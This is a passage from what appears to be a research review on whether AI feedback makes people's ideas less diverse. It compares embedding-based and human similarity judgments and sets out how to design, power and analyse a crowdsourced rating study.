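Readers noticed form as well. Among pairs they judged equally close in meaning, those closer in form tended to get higher overall similarity ratings (a partial correlation of 0.33, against 0.71 for meaning when form was held constant). By form they mostly meant layout, such as whether both answers used lists and how long they were. Embedding similarity correlated only weakly with similarity in list use (0.14) and length (0.08), but more strongly with similarity in grammatical patterns, such as the mix of nouns and verbs (0.53 to 0.54).

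### Why sets may be easier than pairs, and what that means for feedback

Nguyen et al. and Qiu et al. both used the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.92 for batches of 20 answers and 0.42 for single pairs. The two studies used different answers and asked judges different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but there are two good reasons to expect such a gap.

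A score for a set averages over many pairs, so if the software overrates the likeness of one pair and underrates that of another, the errors partly cancel. The sets in these checks also often differed enormously. People who read 20 versions of the same dark-matter hypothesis and then 20 hypotheses from different people are unlikely to disagree about which set is more varied.

Software measurements and readers' judgments may agree about large differences between sets of ideas, but agree less about single pairs and small differences. To test this hypothesis properly, researchers would have to show the same readers the same ideas both in pairs and in sets, with differences of several sizes.

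Feedback probably changes diversity by amounts that are hard for people to see. In the essay experiment with one or two AI assistants, having one assistant reduced the distance between key points by 5%. In Maier and colleagues' car experiment, the idea pools of people who had questions or model-led rewriting differed by about 10% from the pool of people without AI. In the annotators' check, copying a model's answers cut diversity by two thirds. A 5% cut there would have meant about two fewer groups out of 45, and one annotator could produce that difference by grouping the same answers slightly differently.

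Averaging removes only the errors that differ from pair to pair. If forty residents all borrow the chatbot's phrase "a vibrant space for the whole community", the software will rate almost every pair as slightly closer, and averaging over all 780 pairs won't remove that error. A template kept style out of the research proposals, but people revising their own drafts have no such template. So even though software and people agreed well on sets in the existing checks, they may not in a feedback experiment.

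### Two readings of a mismatch

Suppose an experiment on feedback finds that computed diversity fell, but people who read the ideas notice no difference. If enough people rated the ideas to make chance an unlikely explanation, the result has two possible interpretations.

The software may have picked up style that readers ignore. The clearest case is the judges who skipped the identical openings. An embedding also made the opposite error when it scored two ideas about eating fruit as unrelated. Because of this weakness, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* uses embeddings only to check its category counts. But style can't fully explain the software's results in general, since most of the gap between students' and GPT-4's product ideas remained after the ideas were rewritten in one plain style.

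Alternatively, readers may have missed a pattern that shows up only across many ideas. Suppose 20 of 200 proposals are the same skate park with a café. A reader who rates 30 randomly drawn pairs has only about a one in four chance of seeing two of the copies together. Most readers would truthfully report that the proposals all seemed different, while the council, with all 200 on the table, would notice the repetition.

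*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* offers some evidence that people may not notice the differences that software measures. Potential customers rated GPT-4's product ideas as only slightly less novel than students' ideas, although GPT-4's ideas were far less diverse as a set. They also did not rate a student's idea as significantly more novel when its embedding was farther from that of the nearest GPT-4 idea (p = 0.30). The customers were comparing each idea with products they already knew, so a smart water bottle would seem no less novel to them if GPT-4 had suggested eleven similar bottles to other people.

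Asking people to read more ideas at once helps only up to a point. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) argues that human ratings of similarity work for pairs but not for pools of 100 ideas, which contain 4,950 pairs. Sorting a smaller set is a compromise, since a reader with 20 of the 200 proposals would see two copies on average. Researchers can also spread the pairs over many readers, as in *Directed Diversity* (2021), where participants rated pairs from a pool of 600. This makes the average more precise, but the copies still barely affect it, whether people or software rate the pairs, because fewer than 1% of the pairs in the example consist of two copies.

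An experiment can separate the two explanations. If rewriting all the ideas in one style removes the computed difference, style was probably responsible. If the difference remains, and readers notice it when they sort 20 ideas but not when they compare two, it was real but too hard to see in a single pair.

### Which reading matters depends on the purpose

The council wants to know how many different plans it can choose from. Software may measure differences in wording that don't add to its choices. The 19 redundant skate parks did reduce its choices, even if no single reader noticed the repetition, because they took the place of 19 other plans. The council should therefore remove differences in style first, then trust a measure that is sensitive to near-copies, or a count of groups, over the impressions of people who have read two proposals each. The same applies to companies and funders.

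Wording matters in advertisements and short stories, so an embedding that responds to shared phrasing measures a relevant kind of similarity. Readers' perceptions also matter more for these texts, because an advertisement succeeds if it seems fresh to its audience. But people see many advertisements over a year, and a similarity they miss when comparing two may become tiresome after thirty. A study that shows each person only a few pairs can't detect this effect.

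Teachers need to know whether the differences matter in practice, and neither kind of measure shows this by itself. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* found that prompting models for variety, or training them for it, could raise their diversity scores while concentrating their output further in teaching practices that were already overrepresented. A reader who judged only whether two comments looked different could make the same mistake as the software. For this purpose, someone who knows the subject has to decide which differences matter, as the engineers did for laundry, before anyone counts them.

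## How a crowdsourced study of perceived diversity is designed

To test whether AI feedback makes ideas seem more alike to people, researchers need writers and raters. The writers produce ideas, some with AI feedback and some without. The raters then judge how different the ideas are, without knowing how they were produced. Researchers can recruit both groups on online platforms where people do short tasks for pay. No published study appears to have tested a chatbot's comments this way, but two similar studies of messages that encourage exercise provide most of the procedure.

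### Collecting the ideas

Suppose researchers recruit 180 writers and ask them what the council should do with its empty swimming pool. Each writer drafts an answer alone. Software then randomly assigns the writers to three groups of 60. The first group revises their drafts after reading a chatbot's comments, the second revises after reading another person's comments, and the third revises without comments.

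The writers who revise alone show how much more alike ideas become without feedback. The group that receives human comments helps identify the cause of any further convergence. If ideas converge as much after human comments as after the chatbot's, the cause is feedback in general, not many people consulting the same model.

Assigning people to the chatbot or control group after they write a first draft keeps them from putting less effort into it because they expect AI help. The instruction to revise also has to be neutral. In one part of *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, people summarized ten ideas and then revised the summaries to make them as different as possible, after a reminder that people often repeat themselves without realizing it. If only the control group got such a reminder, its ideas could become more varied, which would make the chatbot look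 worse than it is.

Researchers should keep every draft and revision, including those from the control group, whose members revise alone. They can then subtract the change in the control group from the change in the chatbot group. Maier and colleagues left the control group out when they compared first and final ideas.

### Rating pairs

The best-documented precedent is *Directed Diversity* (2021), in which 250 people each wrote five messages to motivate somebody to exercise. Some saw a phrase for inspiration, which software had picked either at random or to be far in meaning from the other phrases. The phrases gave people ideas rather than feedback, but the study's rating method would work equally well for feedback.

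The researchers grouped messages by whether their writers had seen no phrase, one random phrase or one carefully chosen phrase, then randomly drew 200 pairs from each group. Each rater read 30 pairs and scored each pair from 1 (identical) to 7 (very different). The median rater took 8.4 minutes and earned $1.00. The study collected 2,430 ratings, about four per pair. Raters found the messages based on carefully chosen phrases the most different from one another, while random phrases made no difference compared with no phrase. People can therefore notice a difference in diversity by reading two messages at a time, at least when the method used to collect the messages is designed to make them more diverse.

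Both ideas in a pair must come from the same group. A pair with one idea from each group measures how far apart the groups are, and two groups can be far apart even if everyone within each has the same idea. Both ideas must also answer the same question, since a plan for a swimming pool and a plan for a library differ whatever feedback their writers had. Sixty ideas from one group make 1,770 usable pairs if they all answer one question, but only 870 if half answer a second question.

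Raters should see pairs from all the groups in random order, without labels. If every rater scores the same number of pairs from each group, a rater who finds everything similar lowers all the groups' average diversity scores equally. No rater should see both a draft and its revision, and the researchers have to remove phrases that reveal the group, such as "following the chatbot's advice".

On a scale from 1 to 7 with no examples, each rater has to decide what "very different" means. In *Interpretable Directed Diversity*, Wang, Venkatesh and Lim (2021) instead had raters move a slider from 0 (identical) to 100 (highly different) while three example pairs with low, medium and high scores stayed on the screen. The example scores were averages from a pilot study, and raters practised on the same three pairs before they started. For the swimming pool, the examples might be one skate park described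 in two ways, a skate park and a roller rink, and a skate park and a fish farm.

Wang and colleagues also checked that raters were reading. Before the task, raters took a short vocabulary test and had to spot which of three pairs of messages said nearly the same thing. During the task, they wrote down the key concepts of both messages in each pair and ticked the reasons the messages differed. Of the 162 people who started, 125 passed the tests and finished.

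This careful procedure was expensive. The median rater took 47.6 minutes, including practice, to score 28 pairs and earned $6.00. That is about 21 cents a rating, compared with about 3 cents in *Directed Diversity*. The average correlation between one rater's scores and those of the other raters was 0.478. It is unclear whether the examples and checks improved agreement, because *Directed Diversity* reported agreement only for ratings of single messages (0.59 to 0.63), a different kind of judgement.

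### Triplets and rankings

Raters can also do without a scale. In a triplet task, they see three things and pick the two that are most alike. The example in Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, is a suit, a flamingo and a car. Software then looks for similarities *s* that would make people's choices likely, using

chance of picking A and B = exp(*s*_AB) / (exp(*s*_AB) + exp(*s*_AC) + exp(*s*_BC))

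People can choose the most similar pair from three ideas more consistently than they can score similarity, but their choices contain less information. Adding the same amount to all three similarities doesn't change how likely each pair is to be chosen. Someone has to pick two ideas whether the three are nearly identical skate parks or a skate park, a garden and a cinema. So if each triplet contains ideas from only one group, the choices can't directly show whether one group's ideas are closer together overall. To compare the groups, researchers would have to mix ideas from different groups within triplets, build one map of all the ideas, and measure how spread out each group is on it.

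That takes a lot of judgements. Two groups of 60 ideas make 280,840 possible triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues derive a number that is enough to guarantee a reliable map:

number of triplets ≥ (*m* × *d* × ln(*k* + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Here *m* is the number of ideas, *d* is the number of dimensions of the map, and *k* is the number of steps each dimension is divided into. The accepted chance that the guarantee fails is δ, and the accepted gap between the error on the collected triplets and the error on new ones is ε. With 120 ideas, five dimensions, six steps, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 59,000 triplets.

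Far fewer triplets than such a guarantee requires can be enough. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) mapped the names of 30 tools and reptiles in three dimensions. The same formula gives about 9,100 triplets for a map of that size. They collected 3,600 from 18 people, which they considered about ten times the minimum. The map correctly predicted 75% of the choices they had held back, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

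They also had ten people rate all 435 pairs of the same words from 1 to 7. Distances based on the ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in distances based on the triplets, so the two methods gave broadly similar results. But this was an easy test, because almost any method will separate hammers from lizards, while proposals for one swimming pool differ in subtler ways.

A third option is to show raters whole sets. *Directed Diversity* had people read three sets of five messages side by side, one set from each group, and imagine receiving one message a day. They then ranked the sets from most to least repetitive. The carefully chosen phrases again ranked as the least repetitive. The researchers chose this method over triplets because it needs fewer judgements, and asked for ranks instead of scores to force a choice.

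Raters are more likely to notice repetition when they read proposals in sets rather than pairs. In the earlier example, where 20 of 200 proposals were the same skate park with a café, a rater who reads 30 pairs has about a 25% chance of seeing two copies together. A rater who reads five sets of five has a 34% chance, and reads only 25 proposals instead of 60.

Ranks do not show the size of a difference. If one group's sets were always slightly more repetitive, and raters noticed, that group could rank last nearly every time. The council would want to know whether it had lost one plan or fifteen. Pair ratings are therefore a better main measure for a study of feedback, and the study could add a smaller ranking task to detect repeated ideas that pair ratings miss.

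### How many ideas and how many ratings

Suppose the researchers compare the chatbot group with the group that revised alone, and raters score 300 of the 1,770 pairs from each group. If five people score each pair, the study needs 3,000 ratings, which takes 100 raters scoring 30 pairs each. At the rates in the two exercise studies, paying the raters would cost between $100 and about $640, before the platform's fees.

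The 3,000 ratings provide less evidence than their number suggests because they cover only 120 ideas, and pairs that share an idea are not independent. If one resident proposes a submarine museum, all 59 pairs that include it will probably get high scores. A different sample of 60 residents might not include such an unusual idea.

The variance of an average over all the pairs among *n* ideas takes this into account:

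variance = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × [2(*n* − 2)ζ₁ + ζ₂]

ζ₂ is the variance of the difference between the two ideas in a pair, and ζ₁ is the covariance between two pairs that share one idea. We can measure differences in standard deviations, so that ζ₂ is 1. Suppose ζ₁ is 0.05, which means that two pairs with an idea in common have a correlation of only 0.05. With 60 ideas, the part in square brackets is 5.8 + 1 = 6.8, and the standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.062.

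Treating the 1,770 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.024, which is much too small. A difference between groups that looks like five standard errors would really be less than two. The correlation between pairs that share an idea is only 0.05, but each idea appears in 59 pairs, so this correlation accounts for 85% of the variance of the mean.

The figure of 0.062 would apply if raters scored all 1,770 pairs perfectly. Scoring only 300 of them raises it to 0.081. Rating noise raises it further, to 0.085, if five people score each pair and the noise in one rating has the same variance as the real differences between pairs. Two raters' scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, slightly higher than the 0.45 that Qiu and colleagues found for ratings of similarity in meaning.

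The next table shows ways researchers could use the same 3,000 ratings. The last column gives the difference between two groups that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

| Ideas per group | Pairs scored per group | Ratings per pair | Standard error of a group's average | Detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 5 | 0.085 | 0.34 |
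| 120 | 300 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| 120 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.22 |

Scoring many pairs once is better than scoring a few pairs five times. The researchers still need several ratings of some pairs to measure how well raters agree, but a hundred such pairs would probably be enough. After that, only recruiting more writers would improve the study much further.

Detecting effects as small as those in the feedback experiments takes many writers. One AI assistant reduced the distance between the key points of essays by about 5%. Suppose pairs of proposals score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, on a scale where 1 means "identical". A 5% reduction in their 4-point distance from "identical" is 0.2 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 185 writers in each group, even if raters scored every pair perfectly. A study with 60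 writers in each group would most likely miss the effect even if it was real.

Raters can score how different two residents' drafts are, as well as how different their revisions are. Subtracting the draft score from the revision score removes the effect of whatever made those residents' ideas unusual from the start. However, this doubles the number of ratings and adds the noise in the draft ratings, so it is worthwhile mainly when revisions stay close to drafts.

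### Analysing the ratings

The usual way to handle all this is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between groups while allowing for other sources of variation:

rating = average + effect of the group + rater + first idea + second idea + pair + noise

The rater term accounts for people who score everything high. The two idea terms account for ideas, like the submarine museum, that shift the ratings of all the pairs they appear in. The variance of these idea terms is ζ₁ in the formula above. If writers submit several ideas each, the model also needs a term for the writer, since one person's ideas tend to resemble each other.

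The statistical models in both exercise studies included a term for the rater but none for the messages. They therefore treated ratings of the same message in different pairs as independent evidence, so their p-values are probably too small. The results may still be right, but a p-value below 0.0001 is weaker evidence when the model leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested its computed similarities differently. The researchers pooled the essays from two groups, shuffled the group labels 1,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones. This requires few assumptions about how ratings vary. It is easy with embeddings because software can compare any two essays. In a rating study, raters would also have to score some pairs of ideas from different groups, because shuffling can put those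 ideas in the same group.

Finding no significant difference between the groups means little by itself, because a small study can miss even a large difference. To argue that feedback has no important effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin on both sides of zero.

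The choice of margin depends on what the ideas are for. On the scale from 1 to 7, the average would fall by 0.2 points if one pair in twenty went from a score of 5 to a score of 1. The council may well care about a fall of that size, but a company that wants three good slogans may not.

With 60 ideas in each group and five ratings for each of 300 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the equivalence margin is also 0.2 and feedback truly has no effect, the study will show equivalence only about 1% of the time. The largest design in the table would do so about two-thirds of the time. Researchers who expect no effect therefore need a larger study than those who expect a large effect, and they should choose the margin before seeing any ratings.

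### Wording and length

The wording of the question affects what raters compare. *Directed Diversity* gave raters a hint to consider "words and meaning", which is reasonable for short motivational messages. The same hint would be a mistake for the swimming pool, because if two residents both copied the phrase "a vibrant space for the whole community", their ideas would seem more alike even if one wanted a cinema and the other a fish farm. It would be better to ask how different the two places would be if the council built them. Raters could score the writing separately.

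Some raters will respond to how an idea is worded, so researchers can rewrite all the ideas in one style before the rating. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, which compared ideas from teams of people and teams of AI agents. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in about 100 words of plain language, in the third person and the active voice, with instructions to keep the core meaning but remove jargon and invented brand names. Five trained judges then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from, in a random order that mixed the two sources.

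The judges had practised on 80 ideas for each task and met to agree on what the scores meant. Their average scores were quite reliable (0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness, where 1 is perfect). Hu and colleagues did not ask them how alike the ideas were, so it is unknown whether similar training would help judges agree on how alike two ideas are.

Rewriting can also destroy some of what the researchers want to measure. An instruction to remove brand names would have deleted the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle", for example, which was the clearest sign that ChatGPT had given several people the same idea. A model that stretches a resident's twenty words to a hundred may fill the gap with the same benefits every time. One that shortens a long proposal may cut the odd detail that set it apart. A few checks would help:

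- Readers could try to match each rewritten idea to its original, which they would struggle to do if the rewriting had removed too much.
- Raters could score some pairs in both versions. If the chatbot group looks less diverse only in the original wording, the feedback has probably affected style more than content.
- The rewriting should use a different model from the one that gave the feedback, since a model may be reluctant to change phrases that it would have chosen itself.

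Length is harder to control for because the feedback itself can change it. After talking to a chatbot, people may add details that make their proposals seem more alike or less alike. Adjusting for length in the statistical model could then remove part of the effect being studied, for example if the proposals became longer because everyone added the same café. A word limit on drafts and revisions in all three groups avoids most of this problem.

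### Raters who use AI

Crowd workers may ask a chatbot to do the rating for them, or may be automated programs. In the mathematics experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, only 315 of 614 recruits passed the checks, although the researchers had accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 99% on earlier tasks. They suspect automated respondents caused much of the loss. In the two exercise studies, which took place before ChatGPT existed, 77% and 83% of the people who attempted the ratings passed. The checks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much cheating has increased. At a pass rate of 51%, a study that needs 100 raters would need to recruit about 195.

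Raters who fail the checks only add to the study's cost, but those who use AI and pass are a bigger problem, because the study would then measure how different the ideas look to a language model. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal this, because people who paste their pairs into the same chatbot will submit closely matching scores.

Many of the old attention checks no longer work. Asking raters to write down the key concepts of two messages was a good test in 2021, but a chatbot can now do it in a second. Researchers can end a session when somebody keeps switching to another window, as Dong and Yakura did with their writers, though raters can still use a chatbot on a second device. A more reliable method is to have a smaller group rate some of the same pairs in a supervised room. Researchers could then compare the online raters' scores with those of this group, who are known to have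 read the ideas themselves.

Writers can cheat too, and secret chatbot use in the control group would make the study underestimate the effect of the feedback.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Wang and colleagues had crowd workers rate pairs of ideas written with and without AI feedback. The AI was a scoring program, not a chatbot. It gave each exercise message one score for how motivating it was and another for how far it was from earlier messages in an embedding.

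Seventy people each wrote four messages inspired by short phrases and revised each message twice. Between attempts, some saw no feedback and some saw only the two scores. Others also saw highlights on the words that most lowered a score, a comparison showing which edits had helped, suggested replacement words, or some combination of these. In one example from the paper, the advice to "go for some exercise" scores 37% for diversity. Changing it to walking more instead of always sitting raises the score to 54%.

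Another 125 people then rated pairs of messages from four of the groups, using the slider and the example pairs described above. They gave 3,500 ratings across 800 pairs.

| Feedback the writers saw | Perceived difference, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| Scores only | Marginally higher |
| Scores, highlights and comparison of edits | Higher (p < 0.0001) |
| Scores, highlights, comparison of edits and suggested words | Higher (p < 0.0001) |

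Feedback can apparently make ideas seem more varied to readers if it explains what to change. Scores alone left some writers unsure what to fix, and one complained of having no idea which part of the message the score referred to. This fits the expectation that one or two rounds of scores without explanations will do little to raise or lower diversity.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each group contained about 47 new messages by about 23 writers and the statistical model had no term for messages or writers. The makeup of the pairs is a bigger concern. The researchers added the same 50 older messages, which people had written without any phrase or feedback, to each group's new messages and drew pairs from the combined pool. They left out pairs of two older messages when they compared the groups, but about two thirds of the remaining pairs must have contained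 one new message and one old one.

Those mixed pairs show how far the new messages had moved from the old ones, not how much the new messages differed from one another. Maier and colleagues' comparison of first and final ideas had the same problem. Wang and colleagues also calculated diversity from embeddings, and the results mostly agreed with the ratings, but two of their three measures included the older messages and the third measured only the distance from them. Separate results for pairs of new messages would show how much those messages differed from one another.

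Raters' scores for difference also need to be read alongside scores for quality. In an earlier trial with 15 students, one writer accepted a suggestion to replace "organic" with "arsenic trichloride" for a slightly higher predicted score, so the message recommended vitamins made from a poison. A rater could correctly rate that message as very different from the others. In the main study, a separate group of raters found no significant difference in how motivating, informative or helpful the messages were.

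The program also compared each message with other people's messages and rewarded writers for moving away from them, which ordinary chatbots usually don't do. Its effect therefore resembles the push in the swimming-pool model. A chatbot that is given one resident's draft has no information about the other 59. Even with a diversity score on the screen, 56.5% of the writers said they prioritized making the message motivating, and only 12.6% prioritized diversity. The program's two scores also tended to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.44). Feedback on quality alone might therefore make messages more alike, but nobody has yet tested this with raters.
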